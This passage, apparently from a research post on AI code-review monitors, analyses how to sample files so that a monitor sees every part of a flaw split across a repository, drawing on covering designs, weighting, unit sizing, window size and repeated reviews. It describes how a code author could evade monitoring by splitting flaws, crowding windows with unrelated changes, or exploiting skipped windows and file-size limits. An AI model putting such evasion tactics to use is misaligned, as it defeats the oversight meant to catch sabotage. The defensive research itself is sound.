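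The main experiment doesn't clearly show whether the random files helped. The vulnerability was in the patch itself, so a reviewer could in principle find it without them, and no group of reviewers worked from the patch alone. Overman and Bayati also ran a version in which reviewers had fixed criteria instead of random files, but that version also changed the number of patches and the share that were vulnerable. They don't describe the agent as knowing how the system picked the files. Ten draws of four files would give little protection against a two-part flaw. In a repository of 1,000 files, any particular file would appear beside the patch at least once only about 4% of the time.

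### Lists that cover every pair

A defender who wants to check the whole repository without an anchor can use a covering design, which is a collection of equal-sized sets chosen so that every group of t elements is inside at least one set (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995, *New constructions for covering designs*). For code review, the sets are windows and t is the number of parts in the flaw.

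The Schönheim bound, the usual lower limit on the number of windows, is 420 for pairs. Each file has to share a window with each of the 999 others, and a window has room for only 49 of them besides the file itself, so each file must appear in at least 21 windows. The 1,000 files therefore need at least 21,000 places, which takes 420 windows at 50 places per window. The same reasoning gives at least 8,580 windows for three-part flaws.

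The bound gives no method for building such a list and doesn't guarantee that one that short exists. Gordon and colleagues describe a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the window that contains the most groups not yet covered. It often gives good results for small cases, but their program stores an entry for every possible window. That is impossible for windows of 50 files chosen from 1,000, because the number of possible windows has 85 digits. *Covering Designs*, an online database of the best lists known, only includes lists for fewer than 100 files, with at most 25 files per window.

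Treating groups of files as single elements avoids this problem. If a list covers every pair of groups, it also covers every pair of files. The simplest version makes 40 groups of 25 files and puts two groups in each window, which takes 780 windows, one for each pair of groups.

Smaller groups repeat fewer pairs. With 25 files in a group, the same files appear together in all 39 windows that include the group. A theorem in *Coverings*, a handbook chapter by Gordon and Stinson, implies that 505 windows of five groups each are enough to cover every pair among 101 groups. With ten files in a group, each window holds exactly 50 files, and the groups have room for 1,010 files, enough for all 1,000. An affine plane of order 23 gives another construction. It has 529 points and 552 lines, each line has 23 points, and every two points share a line. If each point stands for two files and each line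 for a window, 552 windows cover every pair of files.

| How the defender groups the files | Windows to cover every pair | Chance that the same number of independent random windows shows a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 40 groups of 25, two per window | 780 | 85% |
| 529 groups of up to 2, 23 per window | 552 | 74% |
| 101 groups of up to 10, five per window | 505 | 71% |
| Lower limit for any method | 420 | 64% |

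A designed list is therefore better for a defender who can run all of its windows. If the defender runs only some of them, an author who knows which windows will be skipped can use the pairs of files that appear together only there. To guard against this, the defender should shuffle the files into new groups for each review and choose windows from the list at random. With 283 of the 505 windows, any pair has a 56% chance of appearing together, compared with 50% for independent draws. With 100 windows, the chance is about 21%, slightly below the 22% for independent draws, because files in the same group repeatedly appear together. A defender who can run few windows might as well draw them independently.

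Software testers have compared random and designed tests for programs with many optional features, where some faults appear only when particular features are combined. Arcuri and Briand (2012) prove in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that random tests approach the effectiveness of designed ones as the number of features grows, provided that any features can be combined. They also find that random testing keeps a minimum chance of detection when the budget is too small for the full designed list. Random windows share that minimum, but they don't approach the effectiveness of designed lists in the same way. Each test sets every feature, so it tries some combination of any two, whereas a window leaves out 95% of the files. If no pair of files appeared twice, 408 windows would cover every pair. With 408 random windows, any given pair has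 a 37% chance of never appearing together.

Covering designs and anchored sampling work well together. Once the monitor has seen every pair of files through a full covering design, a change to one file makes only the 999 pairs that include it out of date, and 21 anchored windows cover those pairs again. To track coverage, the defender can use NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, which describes how to measure the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, even tests not designed for coverage. A repository of 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs, so recording when the monitor last saw each one would take very little storage.

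### Drawing risky code more often

The uniform draw is as likely to pick a payment file as a help page. A defender who knows where a flaw would do the most damage can draw files from those areas more often. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files handle payments, logins and permissions, and every window takes 25 files from that group and 25 from the remaining 900.

| Where the two parts are | Uniform draw | Weighted draw |
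|---|---|---|
| Both among the 100 risky files | 0.245% | 6.06% |
| One risky file, one ordinary file | 0.245% | 0.69% |
| Both among the 900 ordinary files | 0.245% | 0.074% |

Since the average can't change, sampling risky pairs more often means sampling ordinary pairs less often. The monitor now needs 935 windows instead of 283 for a 50% chance of seeing a given pair of ordinary files together.

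How far the defender should lean towards the risky code depends on how much worse a flaw there would be. The four-unit shop is small enough to calculate this exactly. Let Lᵢ be the loss from an undetected flaw in pair i, let qᵢ be the chance of drawing that pair, and suppose the monitor recognizes any flaw it can see. The author will use the pair with the highest value of Lᵢ × (1 − qᵢ). The defender makes that maximum as small as possible by bringing every pair worth covering to the same value V, so that

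qᵢ = 1 − V/Lᵢ.

Suppose the defender estimates that a flaw in the form and the invoice code would cost 3 (in any unit of money), and one in any other pair would cost 1. The defender should draw the form and invoice pair 69% of the time and each of the other five about 6% of the time. The table gives the expected loss under this policy and three others. The last column gives the loss if the defender has misjudged one of the other pairs and a flaw in it would also cost 3.

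| Policy | Expected loss if the estimates are right | Expected loss if another pair also costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw every pair equally often | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Weight by estimated loss | 0.94 | 2.81 |
| Use each of the first two policies half the time | 1.72 | 2.66 |
| Always show the form and the invoice code | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Weighting helps a lot when the estimates are right and hurts a little when they are badly wrong. In both columns, always showing the riskiest pair is worse than weighting.

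The formula gives a pair no coverage at all if the loss from a flaw in it would be less than V. This is sensible only if the estimate of that loss is correct. Because the estimates are part of the policy, an author who knows the policy can look for a pair that the defender has underrated. A minimum probability for every combination limits what that author can gain. The easiest way to set one is to use the uniform draw for a fixed share of windows, chosen at random, and the weighted draw for the rest. If the uniform share is ε, every combination has a chance of at least ε × c. In the 1,000-file repository, a uniform share of one half keeps every pair at or above 0.12%, so the least favoured pair has an even chance of appearing within 565 windows.

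The minimum has to apply to combinations of files, not just to individual files. Suppose the repository has 20 folders of 50 files, and the defender shows the monitor one randomly chosen folder at a time. Every file then appears in 5% of windows, as it would under the uniform draw. But files from different folders never appear together, which excludes about 95% of all pairs.

Tests of security tools give some evidence of how often plausible judgements about relevance are wrong. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) tested DeepSec, a scanner that uses fixed rules to choose which files a language model will read. The test applications had 108 known vulnerabilities. For 52 of them, the rules selected none of the files involved, and DeepSec missed all 52 with both of the models tested. Opus 5, the model that did better, found 37 of the other 56. The rules selected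 at least one relevant file for all 12 vulnerabilities in Java but for only 10 of the 34 in Python. In one application, the only file they selected contained instructions for packaging the program. These results are for one version of one tool, and nobody was trying to evade it. Even a small random sample of the unselected files would have given the model some chance of finding some of the 52 vulnerabilities.

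Inspection theory also supports giving every target a minimum chance of inspection, at least when all targets matter equally. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, study a utility that has too few detectors to watch its whole pipe network and an attacker who can strike several places at once. They prove that in every equilibrium the utility inspects every component with some positive probability. The result requires that the attacker can space out the attacks so that no single detector position would catch two of them. If the attacker has too many attacks to space out this way, the utility may do better by never inspecting some components.

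The theorem applies directly when a defender deals the other 999 files into 21 fixed groups for anchored review but can run only seven of the windows, and an author hides the second parts of fewer than 21 flaws in those files. The best policy gives each group a one-in-three chance of selection, so on average the monitor will have a third of the flaws in view. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of flaws, so the defender doesn't need to guess it.

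### What should count as a unit?

So far the defender has sampled by file, which lets the code's author change the odds by dividing the code differently. If the number of files doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the window stays at 50 files, the chance that the window includes both files in a given pair falls to 0.061%, a quarter of what it was, even if the new files contain almost nothing.

Some files are too large to be shown together. If a window holds 100,000 tokens, two files of 60,000 tokens cannot both fit, so their co-visibility probability is zero under any policy that shows whole files. A limit on file size also makes this probability zero for any pair that includes an excluded file. Overman and Bayati never draw files larger than 50 kilobytes, which is a reasonable way to keep the reviewers' input short in an experiment. In a policy known to the code's author, the same limit would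 permanently exclude some files from the sample.

Lidbetter and Lin give an example in which the hider benefits because some places take more effort to search than others. Two objects are hidden in two boxes, one of which takes 10 units of effort to search and the other 1. Each search finds at most one object, and searching a box again takes the same effort again. The hider's best strategy is always to put one object in the box that takes more effort, and to put the other there too with probability 10/11. In code review, the effort is the number of tokens read, so long units are attractive places to hide a flaw for the same reason. This advantage disappears if all units have the same number of tokens.

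The defender should therefore define units by size in tokens. A program can cut long files into pieces of about 2,000 tokens and combine short files until they reach the same size. The number of units then depends on how much code there is and hardly at all on how the author arranged it. A thousand new files of 20 tokens each would add ten units, and the chance of sampling a given pair together would fall from 0.245% to 0.240%. Any 50 units would also fit in a window together because they are the same size. Arcuri and Briand found that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than designed testing when some features can't be combined. In code review, the equivalent would be units that don't fit in a window together.

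The exact size of the units matters less than keeping them all the same size. With units of 1,000 tokens, the same repository has 2,000 units and the same window holds 100, so a pair has a 0.248% chance of appearing together instead of 0.245%. Both are close to the square of the share of the repository that fits in the window.

The drawback of very small units is that they separate code that belongs together. If the program cuts a long function into three pieces, a flaw that runs through the whole function becomes a three-part flaw. Cutting between functions mostly avoids this. When a function is longer than a unit, the defender can make its pieces overlap or always draw them together, though this makes some units larger than others. The defender can also move the cutting points at random for each draw, so that the author can't know which neighbouring lines will be separated.

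Token-based units don't account for growth in the code itself. If a repository doubles in size and the window stays the same, the defender needs about four times as many random windows, or about twice as many anchored ones, to keep the same chance of seeing both parts of a two-part flaw.

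## Does the reviewer notice a flaw once all its parts are in view?

The probability of detecting a flaw in one review is the co-visibility probability c times the recognition rate r. The examples so far have assumed a value for r, such as one half, but benchmarks from 2026 let us estimate it for recent models.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 flaws, each spread over three changes to a web application. The application is safe after the first two changes and vulnerable after the third, as a test program confirms by attacking a running copy. Ten reviewers read all three changes as a single diff, with ordinary instructions for reviewing a pull request. On average they rejected about 75% of the diffs, with individual rates from 61.8% to 90.5%. The average may be too high, because a rejection counted as a success even if the reviewer objected to something other than the flaw.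 It may also be too low, because Steinberg and Gal selected the flaws partly by how well they got past reviewers with the same instructions.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VulContextBench*, found almost the same figure with real vulnerabilities. They checked 111 changes that had each introduced a publicly recorded vulnerability, and marked the code a reader needs to understand it. GPT-5.5 correctly named the vulnerability in 27.0% of cases when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the marked code. So r was about 0.75, and r′, the chance of a correct flag with some of the evidence missing, was 0.27. These conditions are very favourable for a reviewer, because the people and AI agents who marked the code already knew the answer and marked only about 120 lines per case.

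Recognition is improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 open-source pull requests that had introduced a bug. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, put the bug among its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for an agent running Opus 4.6, a model five months older. These agents could open any file, so the scores depend on both finding the right code and recognizing the problem. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. Agents also did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant code, and split flaws resemble these bugs.

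If r is 0.75, the reviewer would catch three out of four two-part flaws using the 21 anchored windows that together show a changed file with every other file in the repository. But each window holds 50 files, most of them irrelevant, and r may be much lower there than in 120 well-chosen lines.

### Correct descriptions, no alarm

One of the flaws in PRWeaver, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, involves a website feature that remembers trusted browsers. Two edits together let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user resets the password. The reviewer described both edits correctly but took them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience, and did not report a flaw. A different context-selection policy would not have helped, because the reviewer had already read the relevant code.

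Li and colleagues measured how common this gap is by letting seven models explore the repositories on their own. Moonshot's Kimi K3 opened 92% of the relevant code and gave the correct verdict on 56% of the changes. GPT-5.5 opened the least, 73%, and gave the correct verdict on 77%. In their final reports, both models cited only about 36% of the relevant code as evidence. A model may understand code that it doesn't cite, so the citations probably understate what the models noticed. The wrong verdicts are stronger evidence that models miss flaws in code they have opened. A defender who counts every file an agent opened as reviewed will therefore overestimate the protection.

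Changing the instructions can change r a lot, even if the window stays the same. Steinberg and Gal gave five reviewers the same diffs again, but told them to read as an attacker would and to name a specific type of weakness before rejecting anything.

| Reviewer | Detection with ordinary instructions | Detection with attacker's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.4% | 94.5% |
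| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, a very small model with public weights | 40.2% | 88.4% |

The small model also raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real pull requests, which would be a nuisance in a busy company. Steinberg and Gal chose the flaws with ordinary reviewers in mind, so an author who expected the new instructions might do better against them. Even so, the defender gets this improvement by adding a few sentences to the prompt, and it multiplies whatever co-visibility the policy provides.

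### Dividing a flaw and crowding the window

The 208 flaws in PRWeaver come from ten open-source projects, and most have two or three parts. Wang and colleagues presented each flaw in four matched ways that all end with the same vulnerable code:

- all the parts in one pull request;
- one part per pull request;
- one part per pull request, with 16 genuine, unrelated pull requests in between;
- each part in the same pull request as a genuine, unrelated change, under a description that fits both.

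Three review tools, each running two models, then read the pull requests one at a time. Another model judged their reports and counted a detection only if the report identified the planted harm and linked it to one of the responsible pull requests.

Dividing a flaw between pull requests never lowered the detection rate in any of the six systems, and raised it by at most five percentage points. The weakest system went from 42% to 47%, and the strongest stayed at 79%. These reviewers could read the whole repository, which already contained the earlier parts when the last one arrived, and they had one chance to object at each step. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that a split flaw can pass because a reviewer never sees its parts together. That can happen when a flaw is divided between windows, which puts part of the evidence out of the reviewer's reach.

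Unrelated code had a larger effect. Compared with one part per pull request, detection was 5 to 13 points lower with the 16 unrelated pull requests in between, and 10 to 18 points lower when each part shared a pull request with a genuine change. Detection dropped most when the reviewer read the whole sequence in a single window. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three tools.

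| Review tool | One at a time, no unrelated changes | One at a time, 24 unrelated changes | One window, no unrelated changes | One window, 24 unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| GitHub Copilot Code Review | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

In the last column, every part of every flaw was in view (c = 1), and the reviewers still missed about four in five. Lack of access to earlier changes had a much smaller effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled the commands for reading the repository's history, detection with 16 unrelated pull requests fell by 4 to 11 points.

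This is a problem for random co-sampling, because a window of 50 files that happens to contain both parts of a two-part flaw also contains 48 files that distract from it. But in PRWeaver, the reviewer had to judge each of the 24 unrelated changes. In an anchored window, the monitor judges one change and uses the other files as background, which may be easier. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model that several newer ones outperform, so a stronger monitor may be less affected by unrelated files.

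The defender can use that difference by clearly marking the changed unit in the prompt and asking a narrow question, such as whether any other file relies on something the change removes. An unanchored window has no changed unit to mark, so the question has to be broader.

### When does surrounding code help?

Adding the right code can also raise the recognition rate. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, annotated 1,000 real vulnerabilities with the statements that cause them, and built a short context around those statements, typically about 2,200 tokens long. This context consistently raised the F1 scores of four models, by up to 13%. F1 falls with both missed flaws and false alarms. They also explain why simple rules for adding code do less well. In one example, a vulnerable function has 67 direct callers and callees, and the flaw involves only one of them. The defender would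 already need to understand the flaw to know which one.

Access to the whole codebase helped most of the strong reviewers in Steinberg and Gal's experiment. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose from 81.9% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 72.4% to 86.9%. The average over the ten reviewers rose from about 75% to about 84%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 90.5%, and the tiny Gemma model fell from 40% to 29%. The reviewers could search the codebase and choose what to read, so a strong model could avoid filling its context with irrelevant files, which a monitor that receives a fixed random window can't do.

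Results are mixed when a program adds the code by rule. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* tested four inexpensive models on functions with known vulnerabilities, shown alone, with the functions they call, or with the functions that call them. The extra code never produced a statistically significant improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% of the functions in every condition. GPT-4.1 Mini dropped from 73.8% to 54.0% when it also saw the called functions, and GPT-5 Mini dropped from 87.8% to 77.0% when it saw the callers. These numbers are hard to interpret because every function in the test was vulnerable. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test could not show whether extra context reduced false alarms.

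Length alone can't explain such losses. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models 100 pull requests in three versions, from a diff with a short summary (about 2,000 tokens) to a fuller prompt that also described how the code runs and which tests exist (about 2,500). All eight scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the simplest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's combined quality score fell from 0.190 to 0.122. An extra 500 tokens is too few to explain the drop, so the cause must be what those tokens contained. However, the score depends on matching human reviewers' comments, and a model that reads more code may raise valid points that those reviewers didn't raise.

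*Representation Matters (2026)* describes a case in which extra code misled a model. Given the source code and a graph of its structure, the model concentrated on a size calculation in an unrelated routine instead of a memory allocation in the function it was supposed to examine. Everything fitted within the prompt's limit, so a lack of space was not the cause. Random windows will contain many unrelated routines, so a defender should expect false alarms as well as missed flaws.

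The effect also varies between models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom? (2026)*, a graph of the code's structure raised the coding model Composer 2.5's yield of real security findings from 72.5 to 87.0. The same graph left GPT-5.5's yield at 80.0 but cut its false reports from 10.0% to 5.3%. Other kinds of added context changed Composer's yield by between −5.5 and +5.0. A defender therefore can't apply a recognition rate measured with one model to another, or assume that a new model will perform as well with the same windows as the old one did.

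### The order of the files

A flaw's position in the context window may also affect whether the reviewer notices it. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different lengths and asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to find them. The models tended to miss vulnerabilities near the end of long files, whereas earlier research on ordinary text had mostly found that models did worst with information in the middle. All of these models are old now, so a defender can't assume that either pattern holds for a current monitor.

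The effect of order may also be small. *Beyond More Context (2025)* reversed the order of the files that a model received before completing code. Results improved by 3% for Python and did not change for Kotlin. Completing code is a different task from finding flaws, so this is only weak evidence about monitors.

The evidence is stronger for human reviewers. Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. In their own study of 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, 56.7% of the files listed first later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. This difference is modest, and part of it may reflect which files come late in the alphabet. They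 also found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds.

Shuffling the files in every window requires no extra resources. It stops the same files from always landing in the position where the monitor is weakest, and it keeps the code's author from predicting where a file will appear, though it doesn't raise the average recognition rate. People who check the monitor's work should also get a shuffled list, or one that starts with the files the monitor rated most suspicious.

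### How large should a window be?

A larger window is more likely to contain all the parts of a flaw, but the monitor is less likely to notice them. The best-known measurement of this loss on a single flaw is Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). Heelan tested OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, on a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The first prompt contained the code that handles one type of request and the functions it calls, about 3,300 lines or 27,000 tokens. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times. Heelan also counts 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false alarms, which brings the total to 102, so either one of the counts is slightly off or a few reports fell into two categories.

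The second prompt contained the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and o3 found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs. Both prompts contained the whole flaw, so c was 1 in both tests and only r changed.

Suppose a defender who uses random co-sampling is choosing between windows of these two sizes, the larger 3.7 times as long as the smaller. The co-visibility formula implies that the chance of a window containing all k parts grows roughly with the kth power of its size, as long as the window holds many units and only a small share of the repository. The larger window is therefore about 3.7² ≈ 14 times as likely to contain every part of a two-part flaw, and 3.7³ ≈ 51 times as likely for a three-part flaw. However, recognition in Heelan's test fell eightfold at the larger size, and the larger window costs 3.7 times as much to read.

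| Large window compared with small | Two-part flaw | Three-part flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Co-visibility probability | × 14 | × 51 |
| Detection probability per review | × 1.7 | × 6.3 |
| Detection probability per token read | × 0.46 | × 1.7 |

With a fixed number of tokens, a defender would therefore catch about twice as many two-part flaws by using small windows instead of large ones, but fewer three-part flaws. This assumes that the chance of catching a flaw in each review is low enough for the chances to add up across reviews. If the number of reviews is fixed instead, large windows would catch more flaws of both kinds.

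By the same reasoning, making a window g times as large improves detection per token for a flaw with k parts if recognition falls by a factor of less than g^(k − 1). With g = 3.7, the break-even point is a 3.7-fold fall for two-part flaws and a 14-fold fall for three-part flaws. Heelan's eightfold fall lies between them, so the larger window improves detection per token for three-part flaws but reduces it for two-part flaws.

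One flaw and one old model are very little evidence for choosing a window size. The fall from 8 in 100 to 1 in 100 is probably real (p = 0.03), but the 95% confidence interval for its size runs from almost nothing to more than 60-fold, and both break-even points are well inside that range. Heelan's second test also showed an advantage of large prompts that the calculation leaves out. While reading the output, Heelan came across a report of a previously unknown flaw in the code for another type of request. A prompt built around the first type would probably not have included that code.

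PRWeaver suggests a less steep decline. Adding the 24 unrelated changes to the window reduced detection by a factor of 2.8 to 3.5. If the flaw took up about as much space as three ordinary changes, the window grew ninefold. The large window would then be the better choice even for two-part flaws, since detection would have to fall ninefold to cancel its advantage. This is a rough estimate because the changes differ in length. Heelan's flaw was also much harder for its reviewer, which found it only 8% of the time in the small prompt, and a larger window may reduce detection more on problems a model can barely solve.

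Newer tests confirm that performance falls with long inputs, but none gives a figure that a defender could put directly into the formula. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models (2026)* reports tests using multiple-choice questions about code, with contexts from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. Some models got markedly worse beyond a certain length, while others declined less. Answering these questions is easier than reviewing code, because the model knows from the question what to look for. *ATLAS (2026)* tested 26 models on general tasks with 8,000 to 1 million tokens. For most of them, scores fell by about the same number of points with each doubling of length up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, the models' scores diverged sharply, and some dropped abruptly.

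*Bigger Isn't Always Better (2026)* reports a much steeper drop in code review itself. Haiku 4.5's F1 score on diffs of 150 to 600 lines was about one-fifteenth of its score on diffs of 10 to 50 lines. But there were only 14 large diffs and ten small ones, and the data mixed artificial examples with real pull requests. The model scored 0.847 on the artificial examples and 0.066 on the real ones, so the drop may reflect how realistic the examples were rather than their size. Sovrano and colleagues tested older models and found that cutting files into pieces of a suitable size raised the share of vulnerabilities found by more than 37% on average. Each of those vulnerabilities needed a fix in only one file, so cutting did less harm than it would with a split flaw.

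### Smaller windows around a changed file

Anchored sampling puts one part of the flaw in every window. For a two-part flaw, the chance of including the other part therefore grows only in proportion to the window's size, as does the cost. If the reviewer recognises flaws even slightly less often in larger windows, smaller windows are better, until rereading the changed file becomes a large share of the cost.

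In the repository of 1,000 files with about 2,000 tokens each, a window of 50 files is about as long as Heelan's larger prompt, and a window of 13 files about as long as the smaller one. Showing the changed file with each of the other 999 takes 21 large windows or 84 small ones. The small windows repeat the changed file more often, so the monitor reads the equivalent of 1,083 files instead of 1,020, or 6% more. Raising the recognition rate by even a tenth would justify the extra reading, and an increase like o3's, from 1% with the larger prompt to 8% with the smaller one, would be a far larger gain.

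If a flaw has two parts outside the changed file, the chance that they share a window falls from 4.8% with the large windows to 1.1% with the small ones. The small windows also take 84 reviews instead of 21, which creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each review had a 1% chance of raising one regardless of length, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 57% with 84 reviews and 19% with 21. Shorter windows contain fewer misleading routines, so the real difference may be smaller.

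A defender can measure the loss by putting all the parts of known split flaws into windows of several sizes, filling the rest with randomly drawn files, and counting how often the monitor flags the right problem. If each size has its own set of flaws, the defender needs about 150 flaws per size for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60%. Using the same flaws at every size usually requires fewer. The test should also include clean windows, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything would appear to have perfect recognition.

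## What is gained by repeating the review over different contexts?

A defender can repeat a review in three ways. A rerun gives the monitor the same window again, a reshuffle gives it the same units in another order, and a redraw gives it different units. Reruns and reshuffles can only help when the monitor failed to recognize a flaw that was fully in the window, because they don't add missing parts. A redraw also gives the parts of a split flaw another chance to appear together.

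The formula for independent windows also applies to independent reviews. If each review detects a flaw with probability d, the chance that at least one of s reviews detects it is 1 − (1 − d)^s. With d at 10%, seven reviews have about a 52% chance of detecting the flaw. This assumes that a miss in one review doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Repeated reviews rarely meet that condition, because a monitor that misses a flaw once is often bad at recognizing that flaw in general.

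In the four-unit shop example, a random window contains a given pair one time in six. A monitor that recognizes half of visible flaws on average might have a 50% chance of recognizing any visible flaw in each review, or it might always recognize the same half of all flaws when they are visible and never recognize the rest.

| Six reviews | Every flaw has a 50% chance each time | Half the flaws always recognized, half never |
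|---|---|---|
| One random window, read six times | 16% | 8% |
| Six independent redraws | 41% | 33% |
| Each of the six possible windows, read once | 50% | 50% |

The formula gives 41%, which is correct only for independent redraws with the first monitor. The last column averages over flaws, but an author who knows which flaws the monitor never recognizes will use one of those, and repeating the review with that monitor will never catch it.

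Redraws catch any given flaw at least as often as reruns, whatever the monitor's weaknesses. Let d_w be the chance that the monitor flags a particular flaw when it reads window w, and let E be the average over all the windows the policy might draw. For most windows, d_w is zero or close to it. If the defender draws one window and reads it s times, all s reviews miss the flaw with probability E[(1 − d_w)^s]. If the defender draws a new window each time, that probability is (E[1 − d_w])^s, which by Jensen's inequality is never larger.

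Redrawing the context keeps part of its advantage over rerunning the same window even when both parts of the flaw are always in view. If the surrounding files make recognition 90% likely in half of the windows and 10% likely in the other half, five reruns of one randomly chosen window would catch the flaw 70% of the time, compared with 97% for five redraws. How much recognition varies with the surrounding files is an open question, since most experiments on repetition have used reruns.

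### Ten scans of the same code

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) present BugStone-E2E, an IBM scanner that turns past vulnerabilities into rules, uses the rules to pick out risky places in a program, and has a language model judge each place. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Every scan sent the model the same 8,115 places in the same 1,345 batches, so only the verdicts could vary.

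Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 locations, but the lists differed. Together they reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, one scan found 55.3% of the 243, three found 75.8% and five found 85.7%. If every location had had the same 55.3% chance of being found in each scan, the formula would give 91% for three scans and 98% for five. The real gains were smaller because some locations were much harder to find than others, and those that one scan missed were more likely to be the hard ones. Wu and colleagues estimate from the pattern of repeats that more scans would eventually bring the total to about 302. They didn't test whether the reported locations were real vulnerabilities, so some of those added by repeated scans may be false alarms.

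The formula overestimated by more in a study of short programs. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review 110 programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading flagged 10.7% of them. If readings were independent, as the formula assumes, eight would together have flagged 60%, but they flagged 30.0%. A second model ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the random variation in output, and its verdict varied on only 3 of the 110 programs. Dong can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the model, but a defender should check that reruns produce different answers before paying for them.

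More readings also can't supply information the reviewer never had. Of the 110 programs, 57 went unflagged in every reading by models from three families. Two models later examined those 57, and both classified the same 44 as cases where the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected.

The Pillow scans had a similar limit. The version that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but only five were among the 8,115 places that the model judged. A typical scan reported one of those five, and the ten scans together reported four, so rerunning the scan helped the model recognize vulnerabilities in the code it was shown. The model never saw the other 16, because no rule had selected 14 of them and a filter had removed the other two. Their equivalent of the co-visibility probability was zero, so no number of reruns could have found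 them without a different way of choosing code.

The scans give indirect evidence about varying the context. Each batch held places in the same file that matched the same rule. When the verdict on one place changed between scans, the verdicts on other disputed places in its batch tended to change too (correlation 0.71). Between batches the correlation was essentially zero (−0.001), so the model seems to have made something close to one decision per batch. A window of 50 files contains 1,225 pairs. If code monitors behave the same way, one poor reading could lose many of those pairs at once, which is a reason to spread pairs over separately drawn windows. But no place moved to a different batch, so the scans can't show how often the model would have recognized a missed flaw with different code around it.

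### Findings that recur and mistakes that recur

Real flaws seem to recur more reliably than other reports. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had five set-ups of Claude models each review ten small JavaScript applications five times. It compared their findings with those of Snyk's own code scanner, which applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

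A finding that doesn't match the scanner's isn't necessarily false, because the scanner also makes mistakes. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user insert commands into a database query, but the function only wrote the query to a log, so there was nothing to attack. In another application, all 25 runs again reported an SQL injection that the scanner had not, and this one was probably real. A defender who only counted votes couldn't have told the two reports apart.

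Misses also recur. In all five runs on the largest application, the best-scoring set-up missed every path traversal flaw that Snyk's scanner had listed (a path traversal gives a user access to files outside the intended folder). *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the full source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, using five different prompts three times each. All 90 attempts on one of the plugins missed the vulnerability. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same result all three times for 19 of its 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, but for ten of those combinations it missed the flaw each time.

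### The same code in another order

Reshuffling adds some variety without changing which units the monitor reads. *Order Matters!* (2024) tested language models on finding the faulty method in a list of methods from Java programs. In the shortest prompts, which averaged about six methods, the model's first guess was right 79% of the time with the list in the best order and 44% with it in the worst. Three random orders also gave more varied results than repeated runs in one fixed order, but the random-order runs used a higher temperature, which may explain part of the extra variation.

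Current monitors may be less sensitive to order than these old models, but a defender who is rerunning a window anyway might as well shuffle it.

A repeated review should probably also start in a new session, without the previous conversation. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review pass did worse than a single pass. The share of reported findings that were correct fell from 26.2% to 21.0%, and the share of known errors found fell from 28.3% to 22.7%. Review in a session separate from the one that produced the work scored best overall, but only slightly better than a single ordinary pass.

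### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Changing the model is another source of variety. Statisticians summarize how much a panel of n reviewers adds with an effective number,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two reviewers. With ρ at 0 the panel is worth n independent reviewers, and with ρ at 1 it is worth one.

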